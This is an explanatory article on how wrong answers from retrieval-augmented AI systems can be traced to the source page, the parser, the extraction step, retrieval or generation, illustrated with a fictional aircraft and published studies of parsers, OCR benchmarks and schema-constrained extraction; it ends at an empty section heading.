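# Attributing wrong AI answers to retrieval, parsing or generation

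## How an answer is built from web pages, and what it means to blame a stage

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes its answer from passages that a search step has just fetched. AI search engines work this way, as do many company chatbots and legal research tools. The model can use these passages instead of depending on what it learned in training. Its answers are still sometimes false, and the fault can lie in the web page, the software that turned the page into text, or the search, rather than in the model. Stage attribution means assigning a wrong answer to the stage that caused it, but "caused" has at least three meanings here, and they can pick out different stages.

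Suppose the maker of a fictional light aircraft, the Merrow 4, built 225 of them, and a user asks an AI system for that number. The ground truth is 225, the correct answer that people checking the system compare with its output.

### From the page to the answer

An aviation site's page on the Merrow 4 has a small table near the top, with 225 under Built and 25 under Still flying. A sentence lower down states that the 225th and last aircraft left the factory in 1988.

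The system handles this page at two different times. Microsoft's design guide for RAG systems separates a data pipeline, which prepares documents in advance, from the application flow, which starts when a user asks something. This matters for blame because a mistake made during preparation stays in storage and can spoil the answer to every later question that draws on it.

First, a scraper takes a web address and returns the page's current HTML, the markup a browser uses to display the page. This copy may lack content that a visitor would see, because some content appears only after a browser runs the page's code.

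Parsing turns the HTML (or a PDF, or a scan) into text and tables that software can use. A good parser removes the menus and advertisements and keeps the table, with 225 still under Built. Descriptions of RAG often skip this step. Microsoft's list of preparation steps starts with the next stage, chunking, and so does the pipeline that Leung, Belbahri and colleagues built for *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025). *PIXELRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls parsing critical and often overlooked. It compares two text-based systems that differ only in the parser. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of factual questions, one answered 71.6% correctly and the other 60.7%.

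Some systems then add extraction, which copies particular values from the parsed text into named fields. From the Merrow page, it should produce a record with "Merrow 4" as the model and 225 as the number built. A system that compares hundreds of aircraft needs such records, but a chatbot that answers from a company's manuals usually doesn't.

Chunking cuts the parsed text into chunks, short pieces that the system stores and searches as units. In Microsoft's scheme, the pipeline then adds a title, a summary or keywords to each chunk and computes an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The resulting index covers the corpus, which is all the pages the system can search.

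Everything so far can happen months before anyone asks about the Merrow. When the question arrives, the retriever compares it with the stored chunks and returns a list of candidates. In some systems, a reranker then processes the question and candidates together, puts the candidates in a better order and drops the lowest-ranked. The remaining chunks go into a prompt with the question, and the generator, a language model, writes the answer. Those few chunks are the only part of the corpus the generator receives. They are called sufficient context if they hold enough information to answer the question. Otherwise, the best result is abstention, in which the system tells the user that it cannot answer.

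A careful developer also keeps a trace, a log of what each stage received and produced for each question, because attributing an error to a stage is mostly guesswork without one.

### Five ways to a false number

Each false answer below starts at a different point.

| Answer | What happened | Where it began |
|---|---|---|
| 210 | The page dates from before production ended, and nobody updated it | Source page |
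| 22525 | The parser lost the border between two neighbouring cells, 225 and 25 | Parsing |
| 25 | The extraction step filled "number built" from the next column, Still flying | Extraction |
| 140 | The retriever returned the page of a sister model, the Merrow 5 | Retrieval |
| 250 | The generator added 225 and 25, although the 25 still flying are among the 225 | Generation |

Leung and colleagues found a real case of bad addition when they asked their system which of two companies had reduced its liabilities more. The generator added two numbers from its context and reported a reduction of $50 million instead of the correct $30 million. It named the right company, so a grader who checked only the name would have passed the answer.

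Each number in the table is enough to tell where it came from, which is seldom true of real errors. A generator given a clean table could also answer 25 by reading the wrong cell. The answer 210 might mean that the corpus holds only the old page, that it holds a newer one which the retriever ranked too low, or that the model ignored its passages and relied on memory. Only the trace can distinguish these causes. The answer 22525 is the exception, because anyone who knows the page can see that two figures were joined together.

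### Three meanings of "the stage that caused it"

The most natural stage to blame is the *first faulty stage*, the earliest one whose output was wrong even though its input was correct. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, explain the idea with tax software. One component computes a person's income, another computes the deductions, and a third writes the tax return. If the deductions are wrong only because the income was wrong, the deductions component worked correctly on its input, and the income component is to blame. Likewise, when the answer is 22525, the retriever found the right chunk and the generator copied the number from it, so the parser is at fault. Leung and colleagues followed this rule when they labelled about 400 responses by hand, because errors early in a pipeline cause more errors later.

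The rule needs a standard of correctness for every stage. Tax software has one, but machine-learned components mostly do not, as Kästner and colleagues argue. Nobody can write down the correct ranking of chunks for every question. If the retriever ranks the right page fourth and the generator receives only the top three, people can disagree about whether the retriever failed or somebody set the cut-off too low. In the case of the outdated page, every component handled the figure 210 properly, so the fault lies outside the software. Leung and colleagues exclude faults in the corpus because their scheme covers only errors that arise within the system.

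Blaming a stage can also mean identifying it as the *decisive stage*, the one whose correction would have made the answer right. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, formalize this for teams of AI agents, programs in which language models act in turns. They define a mistake in a failed run as a decisive error if replacing it with a correct action would make the run succeed, with earlier steps unchanged and later steps adjusting to the correction. A run can contain several decisive errors, and Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest as a convention. *HPFA* (2026), a method for tracing errors in a model's reasoning, adopts the same convention and treats later repairable steps as consequences of the earliest. In a document pipeline, the matching experiment is oracle substitution, which replaces one stage's output with the ground truth and reruns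 the later stages.

The Merrow example shows that the two meanings can give different results. Suppose the parser turns the table into 22525, but the sentence about the 225th and last aircraft survives in the same chunk. The generator receives both and answers 22525, despite the obvious contradiction. The parser is the first faulty stage. But either a clean table or a generator that compared the two statements would have produced 225, so both stages are decisive. The parser is blamed only because the convention is to choose the earliest decisive stage.

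If this generator would instead have added the two cells when given the clean table, repairing the parser would only change the answer from 22525 to 250, which is more plausible but still wrong. Repairing only the generator, so that it relies on the sentence, would give 225. The parser would still be the first faulty stage, but the generator would be the only decisive one. If the sentence were also missing, neither repair alone would be enough, because a repaired generator could not recover 225 with confidence from 22525, and the unrepaired one would still produce 250 from a clean table. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) describes such components as entangled, because fixing either one may change nothing while fixing both helps a great deal.

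They also found that correcting the first faulty stage can make the output worse. They studied a photo-captioning system in which a detector lists objects, a language model writes candidate captions from the list, and a ranker picks one. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the caption put the bear on top of one. When the researchers corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing the glasses and holding the bear, because the language model gave a low probability to a bear wearing glasses.

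The two meanings often identify different steps, at least in agent runs. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the step at which the error entered in 88 failed runs from the collection that Zhang and colleagues had labelled. It matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. Agents also often ignored evidence against an error, as a generator does when it passes over the sentence about the last Merrow. In a set of 95 failures, 68 runs contained such evidence before the end, and the agents acted on it in 7. A language model read the runs and no human checked its labels, so the exact counts are uncertain. The runs also came from teams of agents that plan their own steps, so the rates may not hold for a pipeline whose stages follow a fixed order.

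Written rules for assigning blame assume a particular meaning of blame, sometimes without making that clear. *SearchAuditor* (2026), which audits AI search agents, allows only a message written by the model to be the critical step, never the output of a tool. If the model made a reasonable request and then trusted a bad result too much, the critical step is the message in which it trusted that result. This rule therefore cannot blame the parser when the garbled table arrives as a tool's output. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026) gives priority to the earliest step that corrupts valid inputs, which would be the parser, but its tie-break can favour the point where recovery became impossible.

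A team with a deadline usually takes "the cause" to mean the stage that is easiest to fix. Kästner and colleagues ask which component to fix first on a limited budget. For 22525 the answer is probably the generator, because adding a line to its prompt telling it to compare figures within a passage takes minutes, while building a better table parser may take weeks. The line might well correct this answer, but it would not help on a page where the cells hold 12 and 5, the parser produces 125, and no sentence nearby contradicts it. *CARE* (2026), a system for improving customer-service agents from their own failures, guards against this kind of repair by assigning a cause before any retraining, so that the model does not learn to work around a broken tool. It also keeps a label for failures with several causes or none that anyone can isolate.

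Choosing which component to fix depends on how much the fix would improve the output as well as its cost, and designers can misjudge the improvement. Nushi and colleagues paid crowdworkers to correct the output of each component in a captioning system and measured how much the final captions improved. Correcting the detector improved them by 18%, the language model by 3% and the ranker by 27%. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the ranker.

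### Why "hallucination" does not name a cause

Many people would call any of the five false numbers a hallucination. The word describes an output and leaves its origin open.

The meaning of "hallucination" has also drifted. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation, where researchers used it for translations unrelated to the source sentence. In work on summaries, it came to cover any statement the document does not support, even a true one, and it later spread to fluent falsehoods in general. The paper proposes a definition meant to cover all these uses. It requires a reference that fixes what is true, such as a document, a database or the real world, and a policy for conflicts between sources. An output counts as a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. The test compares claims with the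 reference and does not examine the parser or retriever.

So whether 22525 counts as a hallucination depends on what it is compared with. The answer is faithful to the chunk that the generator received, but it is a hallucination when compared with the facts, even though the generator invented nothing. A model that had only the Merrow 5 page and answered 225 from memory would be factually correct but still hallucinating in the sense used for summaries.

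In legal research, the word "hallucination" can cover failures at different stages. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), which tested that year's versions of commercial legal research tools, counts a response as hallucinated if it is incorrect or cites a source that does not support it. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinations from Lexis+ AI and 20% of those from Westlaw's tool, while reasoning errors contributed to 28% and 61%, respectively. A hallucination could have more than one cause. In some cases, outsiders could not tell whether the model had lacked the key text or had failed to use it, because the products listed the documents they had retrieved but not the exact passages that reached the model.

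*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compared systems that paired the same generators with different retrievers. On questions about a French-language civil code, 8.3% of GPT-5's answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim when it used a keyword-based retriever, and 22.0% did when it used an embedding-based one. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the same change of retriever lowered the rate from 45.8% to 32.1%. Such a hallucination rate measures the retriever and generator together and doesn't show how much each contributed.

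## How parsing loses or changes facts

A parser chooses which parts of a web page to keep, and it can lose facts at this step. It then writes those parts out as one long string, which can change facts because a number in a table no longer appears under its column heading.

### How extractors choose what to keep

The usual tool for parsing web pages is a rule-based extractor, which uses hand-written rules to separate content from everything around it. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) compare three such extractors, jusText, trafilatura and resiliparse. All three have supplied text for large datasets used to train language models.

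JusText cuts the page into blocks and classifies each one by its length, the share of it that is links, and how often it contains stopwords, which are very common words such as "the" and "of". Prose is full of stopwords, but menus and tables of figures have hardly any, so jusText can mistake a table for a menu. Trafilatura has rules for lists, tables and comments as well as paragraphs, and can fall back on jusText. Resiliparse is designed primarily for speed, so it applies fairly simple rules to HTML tags and text patterns.

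Li and colleagues ran the three extractors over the same web crawl and put each output through the same quality filters. Of the pages that passed the filters in at least one version, 61% passed in only one. A RAG system would not normally discard pages this way, because the filters are meant for training data. But the pages and filters were the same, so much of the disagreement must come from differences in the extracted text.

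The rules sometimes pick the wrong part of a page. In an example from *RESCRAPER* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), resiliparse extracted a news page's sidebar of trending headlines and left out the article, which was about climate change and water supplies in Africa. On a page of the MySQL database manual, it kept the sentence introducing a list of what to do after installation but dropped the list, which included a warning that the initial accounts have no passwords. A retriever could still find that page for a question about setting up MySQL, because the title and opening sentence are intact. The generator would then have to abstain or supply the list from memory.

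### What happens to tables

Extractors damage tables in different ways. Li and colleagues looked through sample pages and found that JusText generally deletes tables. Trafilatura converts them to Markdown, a plain-text format that puts vertical bars between cells, but sometimes loses the cells' contents. Resiliparse separates cells with spaces and sometimes runs neighbouring columns together.

One of their examples is a page from a fan encyclopedia that lists the moves of a Pokémon. Trafilatura kept only a row of headings and a single move. Resiliparse kept the moves, but gave the power of one move, Zen Headbutt, as 08080 instead of 80 and its accuracy as 09090% instead of 90%. The page probably contains a second, hidden copy of each number, padded with zeros so the column sorts properly, and the extractor printed both copies.

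These faults lead to different kinds of wrong answer. If the table is missing, the system has nothing to find. Empty cells make it seem that the source has no data. Merged cells are worse because they look like data. A range check would reject an accuracy of 9,090%, but many merged numbers are believable and would pass.

Yu and colleagues report a real case similar to that of the fictional Merrow 4, whose 225 and 25 became 22525. A table row on a page about the Cessna Citation Sovereign, a business jet, gives the country of origin (USA), the year of the first flight (2002), the number built (225), the number in service (225), the crew (2) and the passengers (8–12). Resiliparse ran the headings together and turned the row into "USA200222522528 - 12", merging the two 225s into 225225. The paper's commentary gives the merged number as 22525, but the extracted text it prints contains all six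 digits.

Even if a language model given this string recognizes 2002 as a year, 8–12 as the passengers and 2 as the crew, it still has to divide 225225 between "built" and "in service". The correct split is 225 and 225, but 2,252 built and 25 in service uses the same digits and would be a reasonable guess for an older aircraft. Tools that clean up extracted text cannot restore the boundary, because the digits are already joined when the tools receive the text.

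ReScraper, which Yu and colleagues propose, avoids this by starting from a version of the page that keeps each table row on its own line, with its values separated. A small language model reads the numbered lines and lists the ones to delete, so the remaining lines keep their original wording. The model can also rewrite a page completely. That may be acceptable for training data but would be risky in a system that must report a page's figures exactly.

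Two studies rank the older extractors differently on tables, so it is unclear which is best. Li and colleagues trained language models on text extracted from table-rich pages, then tested them on questions about Wikipedia tables. The model trained on resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, against 3.7% for trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. This test measures what a model learns from the text, not whether it can look up a value there. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the output of seven parsers on 50 Wikipedia pages, trafilatura scored highest on tables, at 4.38 out of 10, and resiliparse came second.

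### What a different parser does to the answers

Wang and colleagues' PixelRAG experiments, published in June 2026, measure how parsing affects the final answers. One of their two text systems uses trafilatura and scored 71.6% on SimpleQA. The other uses mwparserfromhell, a tool made for Wikipedia's markup, and scored 60.7%. Both search all of English Wikipedia, about 7 million articles, in chunks of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words). They use the same embedding model and pass the top three chunks to the same small generator, Qwen3.5-4B.

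The generator alone got 7.0% of the same 1,000 questions right, so nearly every correct answer depended on what the search returned. Only the parser differed between the two systems, so it accounts for the whole difference of almost 11 points.

PixelRAG renders each page as a browser would instead of parsing its text. It cuts the image into tiles and searches them with an embedding model that accepts images. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, then answers from the top three tiles. This system scored 78.8%, but that figure reflects both the use of screenshots and extra training, because Wang and colleagues trained its retriever on about 40,000 pairs of questions and screenshots. The text systems had no comparable training. With an untrained retriever, screenshots reached 73.8%, only 2.2 points above trafilatura. On this test, choosing the better of two parsers affected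 the score about five times as much as replacing the better parser with screenshots.

The weaker parser did the most damage to tables. For 282 of the questions, a table on the page contained the answer. The three chunks included text from such a table for 23.8% of these questions with trafilatura and 5.0% with mwparserfromhell. The systems still answered 66.7% and 48.2% of them correctly, respectively, presumably because Wikipedia often repeats a table's content in a paragraph.

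Wang and colleagues also divided the failures of the trafilatura system into three groups. They had GPT-5.1 check the 100 highest-ranked chunks for each question. If none contained the answer, they called the failure "parser loss" (36.6% of failures). If a chunk with the answer was in the 100 but not in the top three, it was "rank loss" (55.2%), and if the generator received the answer but still got the question wrong, it was "reader loss" (8.2%). Their examples suggest that parsing caused more than 36.6% of the failures.

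The article on the 2010 Champions League final has a table of match statistics, which the parser, trafilatura, reduced to a row of empty separators. No chunk contained the fact that Inter had seven shots on target.

Parsing also contributed to many cases of rank loss. When a Wikipedia infobox (the panel of key facts beside an article) becomes plain text, it is so dense with names and dates that it resembles almost any question about its subject. For a question about the day Salvador Dalí's mother died, the retriever ranked Dalí's infobox first, although it gives only his own dates, and ranked the paragraph with the answer twelfth. The generator replied that the passages gave only the year of her death. As a screenshot, the same paragraph ranked third. Infoboxes displaced the answer in 44% of the 91 cases of rank loss where screenshots succeeded.

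Parsing can make a table rank lower in search results even when all its contents survive. In a separate test, an agent based on GPT-5 searched for the percentage of Indigenous people in each country of the Americas. It made 12 text searches, and the table with the percentages never appeared in the top five. The search that came closest to describing the table ranked the relevant chunk 38th. The screenshot search ranked the picture of the table second. The researchers chose this single run as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But anyone reading the log would see that the retriever had failed to find an existing passage, and would see no sign that the parser had made it hard to find.

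Reader loss can also begin with the parser. The article on the Morgan Prize, an award for student mathematicians, groups winners and honorable mentions by year. Trafilatura flattened these groups into one series of dashes and names. When asked who received the honorable mention in 1996, the generator answered Kiran Kedlaya, who received it in 1995. The correct answer, Lenhard Ng, was in the same chunk.

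The following counts, calculated from the percentages Wang and colleagues give for each system's failures, cover the questions that a table could answer.

| Where the answer was | Failures with trafilatura | Failures with screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the top 100 ("parser loss") | 34 | 5 |
| In the top 100, but not the top three ("rank loss") | 47 | 44 |
| In the top three, but the model got it wrong ("reader loss") | 14 | 29 |

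Replacing the parser with screenshots prevented most of the failures in the first row, hardly changed the number in the second, and doubled the number in the third. Some of the increase is expected because more answers reached the model, giving it more chances to misread them, but it also misread a larger share of the answers it received.

The first row counts five screenshot failures as "parser loss", although screenshots don't go through a parser. The label must therefore also cover passages that were intact but ranked below 100th place. Some of the 34 text failures may have the same cause, so the label is partly a guess.

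Screenshots also need a model that reads images well. With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, an older and smaller model, accuracy was 46.0% on screenshots and 66.1% on text. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, the retriever found the right article slightly more often with raw HTML than with parsed text, but accuracy fell from 55.9% to 26.5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the tags, which make the passages much longer and the facts harder to find. They ran this test only with a small generator, and a larger one might do better.

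### PDFs and scans

A scanned page is only an image, with no text. Optical character recognition (OCR) software has to identify the letters and work out the reading order, columns and tables. Many PDFs need similar treatment because they record where each character goes on the page but not which characters form a table.

In *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024), Junyuan Zhang and colleagues introduced OHRBench, a benchmark for how OCR errors affect RAG systems. It adds artificial errors to text and measures how they harm retrieval. In *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (2026), Sun, wangdexian and colleagues argue that artificial errors don't capture many of the difficulties of real business documents, such as metre-long receipts, tables that continue over several pages, and text whose colour or underlining carries meaning. Their benchmark, InduOCRBench, contains 570 documents of 11 difficult types, with 3,402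 pages in total.

Human annotators corrected a transcription of every page, recording bold type, underlining and colour as well as the words. Sun and colleagues then ran one RAG system on the output of ten parsers and on the human transcription. The system retrieved 100 chunks, a reranker kept ten, and GPT-5 wrote the answer. Another language model graded the answers and checked whether the retrieved chunks contained the evidence. Replacing a parser's output with the human transcription is oracle substitution, so whatever improves must have been going wrong because of parsing.

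A parser's score turned out to be a poor guide to the answers. The table gives averages over the ten parsers.

| Type of document | Parsing score | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Varied fonts | 97.2% | 97.5% |
| Watermarked pages | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Tables across several pages | 40.7% | 63.8% |
| Historical books | 42.8% | 50.2% |
| Text with meaningful styling | 82.9% | 52.8% |

A watermark obscures some letters, but the rest of the sentence usually makes the meaning clear. Historical books are harder because the text may run vertically, and a parser that reads it in the wrong order leaves the generator with little from which to reconstruct the text. Surprisingly, the system got almost half of the questions in the last row wrong, even though the parsers transcribed those pages better than the watermarked ones.

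A parser can copy every character of a contract correctly and still change its terms by ignoring strikethrough. One contract originally gave a supplier ninety days to deliver, with a penalty of $5,000 for each day of delay. Somebody had struck out both terms and replaced them with sixty days and $2,000. The parser ignored the lines through the old terms, so the clause read "ninety (90) sixty (60) days" and "$5,000 $2,000 per day". The language model could not determine which terms applied and attributed the conflict to "drafting errors", although the marked-up contract was clear.

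When a parser drops a strike-through, someone tracing the resulting wrong answer would probably blame the generator. Sun and colleagues compared PaddleOCR-VL, the parser with the highest overall score on their benchmark, with the human transcription. On styled pages, the share of evidence the retriever found fell by 10.6 percentage points, while answer accuracy fell by 41.2 points. On very long and very wide pages, both figures fell by 20 to 22 points, which at least shows that the problem started before the generator. On the styled pages, the trace usually contains the right clause followed by a wrong answer, which looks like a generator's mistake. Only a comparison with the original page reveals the missing strike-through. A better generator would help little, because the information it needs is not in its input.

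The 41-point drop was measured on questions that refer to styling, such as underlined words, bold text or red annotations, so it does not measure the effect on ordinary questions about styled documents. People wrote these questions by hand, whereas GPT-5 wrote the questions for most document types. A model can hardly answer such questions from a transcription that drops the styling. The result shows how a parsing fault can look like a generation fault, but gives little indication of how often this happens.

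Sun and colleagues also gave GPT-5 images of the retrieved pages instead of the parsed text. Accuracy on styled pages rose from 40.3% to 51.6%, which is consistent with missing styling being part of the problem. But accuracy across all document types fell from 73.5% to 52.9%. Together with PixelRAG's misread tables, these results suggest that page images help with particular faults but are a poor general replacement for parsing.

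The paper gives two different figures for how well the system does with perfect text. In one comparison, the human transcription leads to 100% correct answers for every type of document. Elsewhere, the average with that transcription is 89.76%, against 73.54% with parsed text. The average loss the paper reports, 16.22 points, is exactly the difference between these last two numbers. So 89.76% is probably the measured result, and 100% the same result rescaled to serve as a reference. (The answer figures in the table above may be rescaled too, which would make them somewhat too high.)

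The number of errors attributed to parsing depends on the ceiling, which is the accuracy expected with perfect parsing. With parsed text, about 26 answers in 100 were wrong. If the ceiling is 100%, all 26 errors are attributed to parsing. If it is 89.76%, about 16 are attributed to parsing, and the other ten must come from retrieval, generation or grading.

### Why a high parsing score can hide a wrong number

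Most scores for parsers measure how similar the output is to a correct transcription. A common one counts the single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other and divides by the length of the text:

similarity = 1 − (number of changes ÷ number of characters)

If a parser reads 1,250 as 1,350 on a page of 3,000 characters, it has made one change, so the similarity score is 1 − 1/3,000, or 99.97%. Leaving out the comma and writing 1250 is also one change and gives the same score. The score therefore cannot distinguish a false figure from a harmless difference in notation, and either one lowers it less on a longer page.

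Even by measures of this kind, parsers still make many errors. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) introduces PureDocBench, which tests 58 models on 1,475 pages that a program generated from HTML, so the correct text is known exactly. Each page comes in three versions: a clean image, a digitally degraded one, and one that has been through a real camera, photocopier or messaging app. The best model averaged 79.69 out of 100 over the three versions, and the mean across models was 63.84. Compared with clean images, scores fell by 3.3 points on the digitally degraded pages and by 11.6 on the real captures, so a system that accepts photographs should be tested on them.

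PureDocBench combines similarity scores for text, formulas and tables, so its totals do not show how many facts a parser got wrong. Its individual cases include wrong numbers and missing values, even on clean images. One page rates a company on environmental, social and governance criteria. The parser left out the label "Social" and its weight of 25%, but kept the neighbouring labels and all three scores. This left one score without a label, and software that copies values into named fields could easily put it in the wrong field.

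*ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) tries to base the score on how an error would affect a reader. It sorts errors into levels and sets in advance how many points out of 100 each level should take off. A critical error, such as a changed amount or a value under the wrong heading, must lower the score by at least 10 points, however long the page is. A major error, such as a missing value that leaves a visible gap, must lower it by at least 5. Minor errors, such as typos, lower it by between 1 and 25 points, and a different notation for the same content should not lower it at all.

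The score for a page is

S = min(m, c)

Here m measures how much of the page's content the parser recovered, and c is a cap that starts at 1 and falls by a penalty for each detected error, to a minimum of 0. S is the smaller of the two. If a parser recovers 98% of a page but has 0.3 in total penalties, then m is 0.98, c is 0.7, and the page scores 70 out of 100. Averaging m and c would have let the high recovery rate offset some of the errors.

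To test the method, Doulcet and colleagues made thousands of deliberate changes to correct outputs and checked whether the score fell by the intended amount. For tables, the full score got 87.8 on their measure of agreement with the policy, where 100 is perfect. The cap alone got 87.5 and the content measure m alone got 50.0, so nearly all of the agreement comes from the cap. However, they had developed the scoring rules on the same kinds of changes, and an error that no rule detects will not lower the cap.

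ParseBench-2 separates outputs that the text measure in the previous version of the benchmark scores equally. On one page, a parser from Mistral added a table of percentages that was not in the document. The older measure gave both this output and a correct one 98.6. ParseBench-2 gave the output with the added table 58.7 and the correct one 100.

Across 4,317 pages, the best dedicated parser, LlamaParse (Agentic Plus), scored 90.1. The best general vision model working directly on the page images, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 85.7. The two scored almost the same on tables (94.6 and 94.1), and Claude scored higher on text. Most of LlamaParse's lead came from charts, where it scored 92.6 against Claude's 74.1. A team whose documents contain no charts would learn more from the separate scores than from the overall ranking.

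All the researchers work at LlamaIndex, the company that sells LlamaParse. They chose the error levels, wrote the scoring rules and set the weights, and their product ranked first. This does not make the results wrong, but outsiders should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on a difference of four points. The researchers report the detected errors separately from the penalties, so a user can change the penalties without running the parsers again. They have not yet shown that a higher score means fewer wrong answers from a system that uses the parsed text, and they leave that test to future work.

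## How values are put in the wrong field or misread

Even when a parser delivers the Merrow 4's table intact, the extraction step, often done by a language model, can record 25 aircraft built instead of 225. Software can check the form of the model's output, but people can easily mistake this for a check of the facts.

### What a schema can test

Extraction systems usually ask for JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. A JSON schema lists the fields the output must follow, gives each one a type, such as text or whole number, and marks some as required. It can also limit a field to a range or a list of allowed values. A validator is a program that compares an output with the schema, without access to the page.

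Suppose a schema for aircraft has four required fields, and the model fills them from the Merrow page like this.

| Field | Rule in the schema | On the page | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| model | Text | Merrow 4 | Merrow 4 |
| number_built | Whole number, at least 1 | 225 | 25 |
| still_flying | Whole number, at least 0 | 25 | 25 |
| last_built | Whole number, 1903 to 2026 | 1988 | 1988 |

The record passes because 25 is a whole number above zero. It would also pass an extra rule that no more aircraft can be flying than the factory built. The correct answer, "225 aircraft", would fail because it is text and the schema requires a number.

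Constrained decoding enforces the schema as the model generates each token, by removing every token that would break it. After "number_built" the model can output only a number, so it can't output "225 aircraft", but it can still output either 25 or 225. The guarantees from OpenAI and Google cover only the form of the output. OpenAI promises that its version, Structured Outputs, will never omit a required field or use a value outside an allowed list. Google's *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API* (2025) offers a similar guarantee and gives data extraction as a use.

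*When JSON Is Not Enough* (Li, 2026) tested four open models on 300 restaurant orders. With the schema enforced, every output from the strongest model was valid and 81.3% were correct. A weaker model turned a request for two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, into a valid order for two bowls with avocado.

Enforcing a schema can also make errors harder to notice. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models, most of them now old, on 995 messages such as sick-leave notes and equipment requests. It compared a prompt containing the schema with the same prompt plus enforcement.

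| Count across the models | Schema in the prompt | Schema also enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that failed completely | 1,597 | 18 |
| Missing fields or values | 2,879 | 1,169 |
| Wrong values or extra fields | 14,171 | 20,652 |
| Fully correct outputs | 7,791 | 7,646 |

Some of the extra wrong values must come from outputs that previously failed and so had no values to count. Even so, the number of fully correct outputs fell slightly, although almost 1,600 outputs became readable. A program detects an unreadable output immediately but will store a readable one that contains a wrong value.

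### How fields go wrong

*Invalid syntax* is the easiest fault to detect. JSON, unlike JavaScript, does not allow a comma after the last field, so one stray comma can make a program reject a whole record. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) found that such commas caused 31 of 103 failed extractions.

A *missing field* can mean that the source didn't report the value or that the model missed it. *HUGO-CS* (2026), a dataset about a metal-coating process, used a language model to extract experiments from research articles, and the model sometimes left out expected fields for one reason or the other. Whole records can go missing too. In *ExtractBench*, an unrelated benchmark with the same name, Zhang, Lyjak and colleagues (2026) scored Gemini 3.5 Flash at 87.9% on documents of up to ten pages and 27.9% on those over 50. On long documents, systems mostly dropped records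 and seldom misread them. A list that stops after 300 of 900 rows still passes validation unless the schema fixes its length.

A value has the *wrong type* if, for example, it is the text "42" where the schema requires the number 42. A validator catches this, and software can usually convert the value. If the values aren't converted, sorting them as text will put 9 after 225.

*A value from the next column* passes validation whenever both columns hold the same type of data. Headings that span several columns make this mistake more likely. In *Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (2026), BERT, an older language model, had to find companies' cash holdings in annual reports whose tables had been converted to plain text. It couldn't match the fiscal year headings with the figures below them, and scored 0.00%.

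Models also attach values to *the wrong row or record*, even when they have nothing to interpret. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Right Values, Wrong Places*, gave models flat lists of 48 records and asked them only to regroup the records, as one might sort students by school and class. On one structure, Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Values usually moved together, such as a student's name and grade, so the misplaced record still looked consistent. A schema can reject a school written outside the list of schools, but it can't detect a student in the wrong class. When the researchers sorted the input into the order of the output and had the models write each record's full path (school, class, student), three small models made no errors on new artificial tests.

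A *wrong unit or decimal place* can also produce a valid number. A German page might give the Merrow's maximum weight as 1.250 kg, meaning 1,250 kg, and a model could record 1.25. If the maker's accounts list all amounts in thousands, as marked in a note above them, a model that copies 4,812 as the revenue in dollars is wrong by a factor of a thousand. A field's description in the schema can include the unit, but a validator cannot compare that description with the page.

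### When a field must have a value

Suppose the page doesn't mention how many Merrows still fly, but the schema requires a whole number. A trace will show the model writing an unsupported number, although whoever wrote the schema left it no way to abstain that would pass the validator.

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how much the output format affects whether a model invents an answer. The study showed 13 models a social media post with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies, and asked how people had reacted. GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, and in all 40 when it had to fill a JSON sentiment field from a fixed list. It invented no reactions when the list included "insufficient evidence".

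The type of field also mattered. In another test, Usman gave GPT-5.5 support tickets for phone calls that had no transcript. In all 20 trials, the model invented the customer's mood, which it chose from a fixed list. It never invented the required quotation, because that field accepted any text and the model could write that no quote was available.

When fields were required and the output format gave no way to decline, ten of the 13 models invented answers in every trial. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all 40 times and wrote an explanation in prose, which most programs would treat as a crash. An instruction not to infer sentiment made no difference for four of the six models Usman tried it on.

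Usman suggests that training teaches models to treat following a format as a strict rule and abstaining as only a preference. Training isn't needed to explain invented answers when constrained decoding enforces a fixed list without "unknown", because the model then has no other kind of answer to give. But it may explain why the option to abstain didn't help the nine open models, which still invented answers in 60% to 100% of trials. The trials used two kinds of artificial input, built so that the fields had no answer. They show that a format can cause invention, but not how often fields are unanswerable in ordinary extraction.

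Requiring a minimum list length has a similar effect. In *Padding to k* (2026), a schema required at least three requests from a document. One model's list included a statement that the accounting group "realizes that this is a guess on your part". This isn't a request, but it is in the document, so searching the source for it would not expose the mistake. When the minimum was enforced, open models padded their lists 90.1% of the time, and adding an "N/A" option lowered this only to 51.0%.

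In JSON Schema, "required" means only that a field must be present. Its value can still be null if the schema allows that. The programmer Simon Willison noted when OpenAI's strict mode appeared in 2024 that it requires every field to be listed as required, so the model cannot leave out a field that has no value. Allowing null also makes errors easier to classify. Ferguson and colleagues count a missing value as an omission if the page gives one, and a value as a hallucination if the correct entry is null. Adding null or "not stated" to a schema takes little work, but a team should test whether its model uses the option.

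### How often valid records are correct

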